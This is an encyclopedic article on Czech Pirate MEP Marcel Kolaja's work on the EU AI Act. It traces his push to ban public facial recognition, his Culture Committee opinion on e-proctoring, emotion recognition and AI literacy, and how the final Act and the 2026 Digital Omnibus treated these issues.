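# Marcel Kolaja on the EU AI Act, biometric surveillance and automated scanning

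## Kolaja's career and his approach to regulating AI

Marcel Kolaja is a Czech software specialist and digital-rights campaigner who sat in the European Parliament for the Czech Pirate Party from July 2019 to July 2024. In AI policy he is best known for his work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He drafted one committee's opinion on the Act and wanted the law to ban facial recognition in public places outright. He opposed the final version because it left exceptions for the police.

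### From software patents to Parliament

Kolaja, born in 1980, studied informatics at Masaryk University in Brno. He took up European politics in 2003, before his country had joined the Union, because the Commission was proposing a directive on software patents. A patent covers a method, so programmers can infringe one even with code they wrote entirely themselves. In *We need to bring the European politics back home*, an interview with Czech Leaders after his election, he recalled that he had seen the directive as an obstacle to small firms and open-source software, and had joined the activists against it. Open-source (or free) software has source code, the human-readable instructions, that anyone may read, change and pass on. Parliament rejected the directive in 2005. Kolaja later worked as product manager for a commercial version of the open-source Linux operating system, and he helped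 to found Open Cities, which helps Czech municipalities to be transparent.

Kolaja says in *Bio* that he joined the Pirate Party in 2010. Pirate parties began in Sweden in 2006 with a dispute over copyright and file sharing, and the Czech party became the most successful of them. Kolaja went to Brussels with a digital programme that was mostly about removing restrictions. He wanted a new copyright reform, an end to the blocking of online media by country, and protection of fundamental rights online. He also wanted to undo parts of the 2019 copyright directive, including the article he blamed for upload filters, which he called "Internet censorship machines". Parltrack's *19 Written explanations of Marcel KOLAJA* reproduces an explanation of a vote on election interference in which the Pirate members called freedom of speech and the freedom of the internet their core principles.

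In 2019 the party won nearly 14 per cent of the Czech vote and three seats. Its members joined the Greens/European Free Alliance group (Greens/EFA). Kolaja said the group had offered good terms on committee places, and that the liberal group had ruled itself out by keeping the party of the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, whom prosecutors were pursuing at the time. In July 2019 Parliament elected Kolaja one of its fourteen Vice-Presidents. In January 2022 he became a Quaestor, one of the five members who look after Parliament's administrative and financial matters. The Greens/EFA page *Marcel Kolaja* lists him as a full member of the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) and a substitute on the Culture and Education Committee (CULT) and a special committee on AI.

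He headed the Pirate list again for the European election of June 2024 (Radio Prague International, *Marcel Kolaja to stand for Pirates in Euro elections*). The party kept one seat, which went to his colleague Markéta Gregorová, and his mandate ended in July. He left the party that November. Rovensky (2024), in *Pirates on the New Wave*, counts him among several dozen members who left after a change of leadership and a reform of the statutes. In 2025 he became Policy and Advocacy Director for Europe at Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, and he still held that title when he gave the conference talk *Europe's tech sovereignty* (Kolaja, 2026).

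### How the AI Act came about and how it sorts AI

The Commission, the EU's executive, normally starts a law by drafting a proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend it separately. One or two lead committees do most of Parliament's work on the proposal; for the AI Act, these were IMCO and the Civil Liberties Committee (LIBE). Other committees can send them an opinion, a set of recommended amendments that the lead committees are free to ignore. The member who drafts a text is its rapporteur, and each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. Once Parliament and the Council both have a position, they negotiate a common text with the Commission in a closed meeting called a trilogue. Parliament and the Council then vote on that text separately.

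The Commission published its AI proposal on 21 April 2021, the date given in Amnesty International's *European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition* (2023). The Culture Committee's opinion, European Parliament's *Stanovisko Výboru pro kulturu a vzdělávání* (2022), gives 24 April, which must be a mistake because that was a Saturday. The Council reached its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The trilogue ended in December 2023, and both institutions adopted the Act in spring 2024.

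The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as social scoring, where someone rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. Some of these prohibitions have exceptions. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists many of these systems, including software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Most lower-risk systems have no specific obligations, though chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The final Act also has a chapter, absent from the 2021 proposal, on general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

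### Software that already decides about people

Kolaja was writing about AI a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document on how it might regulate AI. Kolaja (2020) responded in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was not just a topic for technicians, because it already affected people who apply for a job or order food. A year later, in *Artificial intelligence determines our lives*, he contrasted the popular image of AI as the Terminator or Robocop with the programs that sort CVs and choose what a social network displays.

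He asks whether people can still move and speak unwatched when such software is used, whether it treats some groups worse than others, and whether a government could use it against its opponents. His examples in the 2021 post include biased search results and the actions of Azerbaijan and Bahrain, which he accused of using social networks to identify political opponents and LGBT people. Better engineering could in principle fix a biased CV filter, but it would make a system for tracking dissidents more harmful. In the 2020 post, he quoted the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as saying that concerns about facial recognition would remain "even if there were a complete absence of errors".

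In *Robocop as a regular part of our lives?*, Kolaja (2020) granted that AI had huge benefits, even for the police and the courts, but warned of its chilling effect on society. He disagreed with the White Paper largely over which applications should count as high-risk. The Commission proposed to include an application only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. It allowed some exceptions, but Kolaja found their criteria unclear. He noted that earlier drafts had also considered whether the effect on a person was irreversible. By July he was arguing that two risk classes were too few. In *Who you gonna call?*, Kolaja (2020) asked for risk levels based on how serious the possible harm was, including harm to fundamental rights.

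None of these posts discusses catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI. The closest he comes is in amendments to a 2020 draft opinion on AI and intellectual property by Parliament's Culture Committee. The draft said that AI "may surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term. One of the amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2015(INI)* appears to delete that clause while keeping the call for human control, transparency and verification. Another deletes a whole paragraph on AI that evolves unpredictably and creates original works. These amendments are weak evidence of his views on AI risk, because they come without reasons and he may have thought the clauses false or just out of place in a text about copyright.

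### The three reports of October 2020

Parliament first responded to the White Paper on 20 October 2020, with three resolutions that asked the Commission for legislation or told it what to consider. The European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative* describes the committee versions. The first set out ethical principles, such as human oversight of self-learning systems. The second would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove fault. The third dealt with intellectual property and asked for effective protection of developers' patents. Kolaja had been his group's shadow rapporteur on an opinion for each of the three, and he later voted against all of them.

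That put him in a very small minority. The resolution on intellectual property passed by 612 votes to 66, according to the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020). Parltrack, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists the vote on the liability resolution as 626 to 25. The Greens/EFA group had nearly seventy members, so most of them cannot have voted with him on liability.

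He wrote that he had numerous reasons, and in the subtitle of his post he said that Parliament had not dealt properly with mass surveillance. His allies on this outside Parliament included Access Now, which later employed him, and the digital-rights network EDRi. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *European Parliament adopts resolutions on AI* quotes them as calling the ethics resolution "cautious and restrained on fundamental rights".

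Kolaja's amendments from the spring show a second disagreement, over intellectual property, and reflect his earlier campaigning against software patents. The rapporteur, Stéphane Séjourné, said in Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing protection did not suit tomorrow's technologies and needed an update. Kolaja wanted less protection in several places. He proposed that the Commission repeal the special EU right in databases, that Parliament look for evidence of real market failure before worrying about the creative industries, and that developers face fewer barriers to text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. He argued that fewer barriers would also make AI fairer, because the best way to reduce bias is to train on as much data as possible. That is too simple, since a larger collection of biased hiring decisions is still biased,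 but it explains why he saw copyright as a kind of AI safety problem.

Kolaja's position on liability is harder to interpret because he agreed with much of the aim of the proposed rules. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2014(INL)* includes an amendment stating that the complexity of AI can make fault "nearly impossible to prove", and in July he had suggested reversing the burden of proof in specific cases. He also warned against rules that would deter volunteers who write free software together. The EU later came close to his position on both points in a different law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases and excludes free software not supplied commercially.

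### Bans without exceptions for governments

Kolaja set out his general remedies most fully in early 2022, when he was about to present his draft opinion on the AI Act. The first was that bans must bind governments too. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, he pointed to Hungary, whose government he accused of persecuting journalists in the name of national security, and to China, which also justifies social scoring on security grounds. Governments that abuse their powers can use an exception written for those that don't. The usual safeguard, requiring a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, is only as effective as the judge is independent, and Kolaja worried most about countries where he thought that independence was at risk.

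The same post describes a general exemption that was not in the proposal the Commission published on 21 April 2021. Kolaja wrote that the prohibitions did not apply to public authorities acting for public security in line with EU law, so authorities could monitor people's location, private communications and activity on social networks. The proposal's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. Its security exceptions applied only to the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police. It had no ban on general monitoring of location or messages, so nobody could be exempt from one.

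He was most likely describing an earlier draft, which leaked to the press in the week before publication. That draft prohibited indiscriminate surveillance but exempted public authorities on grounds of public security. His post also mentions a letter that 116 members had signed "last month", which fits a letter sent to the Commission in March 2021 but does not fit early 2022, so parts of the text may have been a year old.

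Kolaja's narrower complaint about the Commission's proposal was correct. On the day it was published, he said in a joint press release, Patrick Breyer's *Commission’s proposal for regulation on AI opens door for biometric mass surveillance*, that biometric identification only looked banned and that "wide exemptions still remain". The final Act excludes more than the proposal did in one respect, since it doesn't cover systems used solely for national security, whereas the Commission had excluded only military ones.

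### Outside assessment of high-risk systems

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the proposal, most providers would do this assessment themselves and declare their own product compliant, without a decision by any authority. Kolaja thought this far too weak for software that filters job applications or monitors students in remote exams, and he wanted a third party to do the check.

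His example was a Dutch system that tried to predict who would break labour law or commit tax fraud, which the Netherlands had stopped because it violated fundamental rights. The description matches SyRI, which combined several agencies' records to flag people for investigation for welfare fraud and similar offences. A court in The Hague halted it in February 2020. SyRI is a good example of a high-risk system, but it supports the case for outside assessment less directly, because the court's main objection was that nobody could verify how the system worked. The state had kept the risk model secret, partly to prevent people from adjusting their behaviour to it.

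In the memorandum attached to its proposal, the Commission argued against compulsory outside assessment on the grounds that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. It preferred internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards. It also estimated that verification would cost about 3,000 to 7,500 euros for a system worth about 170,000 euros. That cost is manageable, though it is a heavier burden for a small firm that updates its product often. The shortage of competent auditors seems the better objection, because a certificate from an outsider who cannot judge the system would mostly give false comfort. But the shortage is a reason to phase the duty in, and it does not remove the conflict of interest that Kolaja described.

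The Act as adopted in 2024 stays close to the Commission's proposal. Providers of nearly all the systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, credit and education, assess their own compliance. An outside body must assess biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards, and AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already exist for those products. A provider may also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so avoid most of the duties, if it documents and registers that judgement. Public bodies must generally make their own assessment of a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

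### Open code and data

Kolaja's third remedy comes from his earlier profession. He objected that under the proposal the public would see only non-technical documentation, and he wanted authorities and civil society to be able to audit a system at any time. It is not quite clear whether he would have required companies to be open or only encouraged it. In spring 2020 he wrote that companies "should be encouraged" to release training code and data under an open licence. That July he wrote that all players should publish their source code, which sounds like a duty. In 2022 he again favoured encouragement, while also calling free and open-source software the solution.

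Companies reply that code and data are trade secrets, and that a rival could copy in a week what took years to build. Kolaja did not accept that such confidentiality was compatible with a right to study how a system works. The security objection is harder to answer, because attackers can read published code, and people whom a fraud detector looks for can learn to avoid it, as the Dutch state feared. Kolaja argued in 2020, as open-source advocates do, that more readers find more faults. That argument works better for ordinary bugs than for a detector that depends on its targets not knowing how it works. Publishing training data should also trouble a defender of privacy, because the data often contain personal information that nobody may lawfully publish. And source code alone explains little about a system whose behaviour comes from training, which is why Kolaja asked for the data as well,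 and for audits that could be repeated as the system changed.

The final Act gives authorities much of the access he wanted but gives the public very little. Supervisors can inspect a high-risk system's technical documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code by reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge conformity and other ways of testing have fallen short. They must keep what they learn confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can ask for the documentation. Journalists, academics and campaign groups have no right to audit anything and can only consult a public register, which omits the details of police and migration systems. Free software is exempt from the Act unless the system is high-risk.

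## The Culture Committee's opinion on the AI Act

On 13 July 2021 the Culture and Education Committee appointed Kolaja rapporteur for its opinion, which gave him his best chance to write these ideas into the Act. The committee deals with schools, media, culture and sport, so much of the Act lay outside its field. But it had a stronger position than most committees that give an opinion, because Parliament made it an associated committee in December 2021. The lead committees must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote if they concern matters for which that committee alone is responsible. The lead committees' report, European Parliament (2023), lists two other associated committees: Industry, with Eva Maydell as rapporteur, and Legal Affairs, with Axel Voss.

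### Kolaja's draft

Kolaja had planned to present his draft in mid-February 2022, but the committee debated it on 15 March, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). His short justification summarising the draft still opens the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022). In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Whittaker, a lawyer at the firm Burges Salmon, quotes several clauses and attributes them to the committee. They must come from the draft, because Burges Salmon's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act one year on and further proposed amendments* mentioned them about two months before the committee voted.

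The draft would have added four kinds of software to the high-risk list in Annex III: programs that monitor students during tests, programs that determine what a student should study, programs that write or spread news articles for media outlets, and programs that recommend or rank audiovisual content. It would also have rewritten much of Article 5. Kolaja wanted to remove the police exceptions for biometric identification, cover identification from recordings as well as live footage, and extend the ban on social scoring from public authorities to companies.

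Kolaja's changes to the ban on manipulation went furthest. The Commission's proposal would have prohibited only subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. Kolaja deleted the word "subliminal" and added economic harm, so the ban could have covered any technique that materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cost someone money. That would have prohibited some nasty sales methods, but it is unclear whether it would also have prohibited ordinary advertising that persuades people to buy things they can't afford.

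The opinion ends with a voluntary list of fifteen people and organisations that gave Kolaja input. It includes EDRi, Access Now, the consumer federation BEUC, the European Disability Forum, two library associations and Defenddigitalme, a British group that campaigns on children's data. It also includes Huawei and Scio.cz, a Czech company that sets entrance exams. The list does not record what any of them asked for, so Huawei's presence is not evidence that the opinion adopted any of its requests.

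### How Article 5 dropped out

Committee members had until 22 March to propose amendments. These amendments are numbered from 54, which suggests that Kolaja's draft contained the first 53. Dace Melbārde, who negotiated for the conservative ECR group, tabled 52, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Martina Michels of the Left tabled 27. The committee adopted some of them almost unchanged and took her definition of "cultural institutions" word for word. Parltrack's *Activities of Martina MICHELS related to 2021/0106(COD)* also shows that she wanted to delete the police exceptions, so at least one other negotiator agreed with Kolaja on that.

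Kolaja also amended his own draft. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists two further bans he proposed for Article 5, one on emotion recognition (amendment 184) and one on e-proctoring of minors (amendment 185).

The committee had intended to vote in mid-May but voted on 15 June 2022. None of the 71 amendments it adopted changes Article 5. According to a press release of that day, European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), most of the shadow rapporteurs thought the article was outside the scope of the opinion, and the negotiators left it to the lead committees. That reason is easy to accept for police cameras, which are the Civil Liberties Committee's responsibility, but weaker for a ban that concerned schoolchildren in exams. That ban was dropped too because it would also have been in Article 5.

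The committee adopted the opinion by 24 votes to none, with no abstentions. Its supporters ranged from the Left to the far-right ID group, and a text with a complete ban on facial recognition would probably not have united them. In his short justification, Kolaja still says that he proposes such a ban. The justification can differ from the adopted text because the rapporteur is personally responsible for it and the committee does not vote on it. Anyone who reads only the first page will therefore misunderstand what the committee adopted.

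The committee did address the biometric rules indirectly. Article 5 restricts identification by the police in "publicly accessible spaces", which the Commission had defined as physical places. The committee deleted "physical" and added virtual places to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. These changes would have extended the restriction to, for example, live face recognition on a public video stream. The final Act restored the limit to physical places. In another recital, the committee kept the Commission's view that remote identification, live or from recordings, should be high-risk. Kolaja voted for the committee's text in June, although his own amendment to that recital in the lead committees called for a prohibition.

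The opinion also includes almost none of the other remedies he had set out that winter. The committee proposed nothing on third-party assessment or publishing source code. The closest provision is a new Article 4a, which sets general principles for all AI, including that systems should be auditable. Parliament kept such an article in its June 2023 position, but the trilogue reduced it to a recital.

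| Subject | Kolaja's proposal | Committee's opinion (2022) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification in public | Ban without police exceptions | High-risk; Article 5 unchanged | Ban on real-time use by police, with exceptions; otherwise mostly high-risk |
| Social scoring | Extend ban to companies | Article 5 unchanged | Ban covers companies |
| E-proctoring | High-risk; ban for minors | High-risk | High-risk |
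| Emotion recognition | Ban except for health and research | No ban; high-risk in exams | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| Study-choice systems | High-risk | High-risk | Partly covered |
| AI literacy | No separate amendment in his name | New duty (Article 4b) | Shorter duty (Article 4) |
| Machine-generated news | High-risk | Labels for deceptive text | Disclosure, unless an editor is responsible |
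| Recommendation of news and culture | High-risk | Disclosure of main parameters | No specific duty |

The last column should not be read as a list of Kolaja's successes. The Act bans social scoring by companies, as he proposed, but there is little reason to think that he caused this. His own committee had dropped the idea. The Slovenian presidency of the Council had already extended the ban to companies in a compromise text in November 2021, months before he presented his draft, and Parliament's lead committees wanted the extension too.

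### E-proctoring

E-proctoring spread during the pandemic, when schools and universities could not hold exams in person. A student typically installs a program, shows an identity card to the webcam and turns the camera around the room. During the exam, the software records the camera, microphone and screen, and flags moments when it detects no face, a second face, eyes that keep leaving the screen, a voice or an object that might be a phone. Some products combine these flags into a suspicion score. A teacher or an employee of the provider then usually watches the flagged passages and decides whether to take the matter further.

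All of these events have innocent explanations. A student who shares a room or looks after a small child will set off the microphone more often than one who lives alone. Someone who reads questions aloud because of a disability may look like someone talking to an accomplice. In the June press release, Kolaja gave the example of software wrongly reporting that a student with darker skin than the people in the training data is holding a dark object. He cited no source. In a better-known fault, face detection fails to find a dark face, especially in poor light, and the software reports the student as absent or doesn't start the exam.

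Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, made that complaint, saying she had to shine a lamp in her face throughout her exams. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to prove that it had not discriminated. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had proved this in her case, but criticised how it had handled her complaint. The case shows how hard it is for one student to prove that a detector works less well for a whole group, since the company has the data.

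If few students cheat, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. If 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag 16 cheats and 49 honest students, so about three in four of the suspects are innocent. These figures are illustrative, and real rates vary by product and by how strictly the teacher sets the software. Much therefore depends on who watches the recording and whether they start by assuming that the software is probably right.

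Kolaja wanted to ban e-proctoring for minors and allow it for adults as a high-risk system. The recital he drafted for the ban is based more on the school's power over its pupils than on the software's errors. Because of that power, a pupil can't freely refuse to let software watch their bedroom, and more accurate software would not remove this objection. But the ban would have applied only to AI, so a teacher could still have watched thirty pupils in their bedrooms over ordinary webcams. It could also have prevented a pupil who was too ill to travel from sitting an exam, if the school had nobody to supervise it. The argument also extends to students over eighteen, because a university has a good deal of power over its students too.

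The committee adopted only the high-risk listing, as amendment 69. The amendment filled a gap in the Commission's list, which included systems that assess students. That covers software that marks an exam but does not clearly cover software that only looks for cheating. The committee's phrase "prohibited behaviour of students during tests" also appears in Parliament's position of June 2023 and in the final Annex III, which has an entry for systems that monitor and detect such behaviour.

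This is better evidence of influence than exists for social scoring, but it is not proof. Members of the lead committees tabled their own amendments on education, and campaign groups often send the same draft to several offices. The lead rapporteurs had begun to lengthen the high-risk list before Kolaja's committee voted, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* reported in May 2022.

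Under the Act, the provider of a proctoring system has the usual high-risk duties. The school or university must assign oversight to someone competent and tell students that it uses the system. Providers will struggle to use the exemption for systems without significant risk, because it doesn't cover systems that profile people. They will assess their own compliance, despite Kolaja's objections.

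The committee made one odd exception, adding to the recital on education that AI which checks exam papers for plagiarism should not be high-risk. Kolaja's main argument for regulating e-proctoring was that "it makes a huge difference whether you pass the exam or not", and a false accusation of plagiarism can also decide whether a student passes.

### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel from their faces, voices or bodily reactions. Kolaja's amendment 184 would have banned them except for medical care, public health and research. He gave his reasons in European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), a press release of 31 March. He argued that people in different cultures show feelings differently and that the same expression can have several causes. A job applicant may look tense because interviews are stressful, and the software may classify the applicant as lying. He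 accepted that the technology could help research on autism, but feared that companies would then reuse it for targeted advertising.

The EU's data protection authorities had already called for a ban on inferring emotions in June 2021, with exceptions for health and research, and the recital Kolaja drafted follows their wording closely. His committee did not adopt his proposal. For exams, it instead listed the monitoring of students' "behaviour and emotion" as a high-risk use, which would have made it legal under conditions.

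On this point the law is stricter than the committee's opinion. Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban covers Kolaja's example of a job interview. They also allow e-proctoring software to track where a student is looking, but not to infer that the student is anxious. Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and generally requires that people be told when they are exposed to it. Advertisers may therefore still use it if they meet the Act's requirements. Parliament had also wanted to ban its use by the police and at borders, but gave that up in the trilogue.

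### Study choice and AI literacy

Kolaja worried that a study-choice program trained on past students would recommend computing only to boys. The committee adopted his listing of such systems as amendment 68, which covers software that determines a student's programme or area of study. The final Annex III is worded differently and includes systems that decide on admission, assign people to institutions, assess the level of education a person can receive, or evaluate a student's results. A program that steers a girl away from computing may fall outside the annex if it does not affect her admission or level and does not rely on evaluating her results.

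Of the opinion's proposals, the one on AI literacy can be traced most clearly into the law. The committee proposed a new Article 4b, under which the EU and the member states would promote knowledge about AI "in view of allowing a democratic control of AI systems". Providers and users would have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. A company would also have needed trained staff to comply with the rules on transparency and human oversight. IEU Monitoring (2022) reported literacy as one of the main points of the vote.

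Parliament adopted the committee's literacy article in 2023. The Act keeps the duty on companies and other organisations as Article 4, with much of the committee's wording, including the instruction to consider the staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training". It softens the duty with the words "to their best extent" and drops the separate duty on governments. The committee can fairly take credit for the article, but Kolaja's own share is less certain, because literacy appears neither in his short justification nor among the amendments he tabled in his own name. As rapporteur he would have negotiated the compromise, but another member may well have proposed the article first.

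### News and recommendation systems

Kolaja gave political reasons for listing media systems as high-risk. In the passage Whittaker quotes, the draft warned that they could spread disinformation, affect elections and reduce cultural and linguistic diversity. The lead rapporteurs had a similar idea for programs that write complex texts such as news articles. In *AI Act* (2022), the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, argued that such systems should not be high-risk by default, since its members' editors review what the tools produce. Its members were using AI to translate and recommend news across borders, and a high-risk label would have put the same duties on them as on a site that publishes unchecked machine-written text.

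The Culture Committee left the media out of Annex III and chose disclosure rules instead. Under its amendment 55, anyone who used AI to recommend or rank news and cultural content would have had to publish the main parameters. The committee also extended the duty to label deep fakes, meaning deceptively realistic artificial content, to cover text as well as images, sound and video. It removed the exemption from that duty for criminal investigations, a small win for Kolaja's view of exceptions, but the final Act restored the exemption.

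The Act does require those who use AI to make deep fakes to disclose this "clearly and distinguishably", according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Those who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption largely meets the broadcasters' objection, but it also means that readers of an edited newspaper need not be told that a machine wrote an article. The Act has no equivalent of amendment 55 for recommendation systems. In 2023 Parliament wanted to class the largest social networks' recommendation systems as high-risk, but negotiators removed that entry in the trilogue. The main EU rules on these systems are in the Digital Services Act.

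### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that mattered most to the committee, the duties for the systems in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, simplifies and delays some of the Act's requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Annex III duties were due to apply six days later. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date.

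So students will wait until then for the safeguards on e-proctoring, five and a half years after the committee's vote. Some will wait longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only once its provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. In the meantime, a student who disputes a proctoring flag has to rely mainly on data protection and equality law. The Omnibus leaves in place the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, which has applied since February 2025. It also adds two prohibitions to Article 5. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

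The Omnibus weakened the article on AI literacy. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to replace the duty on companies with encouragement from governments. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, the outcome was milder because organisations must still promote adequate knowledge of AI, though they no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a specific level.

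## The attempt to ban facial recognition in public places

After his own committee left Article 5 unchanged, Kolaja sought a ban on all remote biometric identification in public through the lead committees. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their participation, by comparing their features, usually their faces, with a database.

### From camera image to alert

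The software first finds the faces in a camera image. For each face, a neural network produces a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. The system compares this template with those of the people on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold, an operator gets an alert, compares the two pictures and may send an officer to stop the person. Police can do this in real time, as people pass the camera, or later with recorded footage. The AI Act calls the later use "post" identification.

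Recognising a phone's owner to unlock it is easier than identifying a person from a database. Zulehner (2024), in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the first task verification, because the software compares a face with only one stored face. In identification, the software compares it with every face in the database, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a person checked against 1,000 strangers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a false alert. With 10,000 strangers, the chance is about 1 per cent.

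Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and the police want 10 of them. If the system falsely matches 0.1 per cent of passers-by and detects 90 per cent of the wanted people, the police get about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones, so about eleven in twelve alerts point to the wrong person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. If it cut the false-match rate to 0.01 per cent and detection to 80 per cent, there would be about 10 false alerts and 8 true ones. At the original threshold, an operator who spotted nine in ten of the false alerts would also leave about 10, but this is hard because the software only sends the operator people who resemble a wanted person. Either way, the system still scans all 100,000 faces.

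The rates vary enormously in practice. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) says that the systems London police piloted were accurate only about 19 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of alerts, not of all faces, that researchers could confirm as correct (8 out of 42). The technology has improved a lot since those trials. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a far lower rate than in the example above.

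### Kolaja's arguments

Kolaja made his fullest case for a ban in a 2021 post, *NGOs call for a ban on facial recognition without loopholes*. One of his arguments is that online shoppers can, to some extent, refuse cookies or use private browsing, but people who walk past a camera can't refuse to have their faces read. This is a good argument against shops, which generally need explicit consent to identify customers by their faces. It is weaker against the police, who don't ask suspects for consent to take fingerprints. But police take fingerprints from particular people for a reason, whereas a live camera reads everyone's face.

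He also argued that errors affect some people more than others, and mentioned travellers whom passport control failed to recognise because of their light or dark skin. A missed match at a passport gate causes a delay, but a false match in the street can lead the police to stop an innocent person. There is good evidence that false matches are unequal too. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST found that many algorithms confused Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones, though the best showed little difference. Eight of the ten people in London's recent false alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but they don't suggest the problem has gone away.

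His third concern was anonymity, particularly at protests. He imagined a camera recognising a demonstrator, whose social score then falls and who can no longer get a loan. He said this is how China works, but China has no single national score of that kind. A Russian case that Kolaja did not cite is better evidence. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police identified him and arrested him a few days later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

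Kolaja's main argument was about who might control the cameras. In the 2021 post he returned to Azerbaijan and Bahrain, added China, and warned that authoritarian governments in Europe could use facial recognition against journalists. Elsewhere he gave Hungary as an example. When he presented his draft opinion in March 2022, he warned against giving "a blank cheque" to governments in Europe that would use the technology to persecute their own people (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Marcel Kolaja calls for a ban on facial recognition* (2022)). In the plenary debate of June 2023, he told members, "Imagine your favourite example of the worst politician in your country", and asked if they would want that person to have the remote control (European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023)).

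Perfect accuracy would weaken only the argument about errors. It would strengthen the argument about persecution, because a government could find its critics more reliably. A national government could not repeal an EU ban on its own, and if it ignored the ban, it would still need time to build a camera network from nothing. The more serious gap is that the Act does not cover national security, so even Kolaja's full ban would not have bound the intelligence services.

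### The case for exceptions

Supporters of exceptions said a few emergencies justify scanning a crowd. If someone has abducted a child, the police may have only a photograph and a few hours, and officers can't watch every camera in a city. The police face the same problem with a terrorist they expect to attack soon. In the 2023 debate Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal, accepted that some uses were inadmissible but said exceptions should exist only with a judge's authorisation. On this view the judge guards against abuse, as with phone tapping, which democracies also allow.

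Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead rapporteurs, had said in his opening speech that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety. The example that did most to spread the technology is not very convincing either. Zulehner recalls that an airport camera in Portland, Maine, filmed two of the hijackers on 11 September 2001, which led people to ask whether facial recognition could have stopped them. But neither man was on a terrorist watchlist, so the system would have had nothing to match. The missing child is a better example, because the police know whom they are looking for, but it justifies searching for that child for a few hours, not a permanent system with a database of thousands.

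### From the 2021 proposal to the trilogue

Kolaja had worked on police use of AI before the AI Act. Parltrack's *2 Opinions of Marcel KOLAJA* lists him as author of IMCO's opinion on AI in criminal law. That opinion contributed to a resolution that Parliament adopted on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission to ban any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. It also called for a moratorium on police facial recognition for identification, except to identify victims of crime. The Civil Liberties Committee led the work on the resolution, so its wording is not evidence of Kolaja's influence. The resolution was not binding, but it showed that a majority might support a ban.

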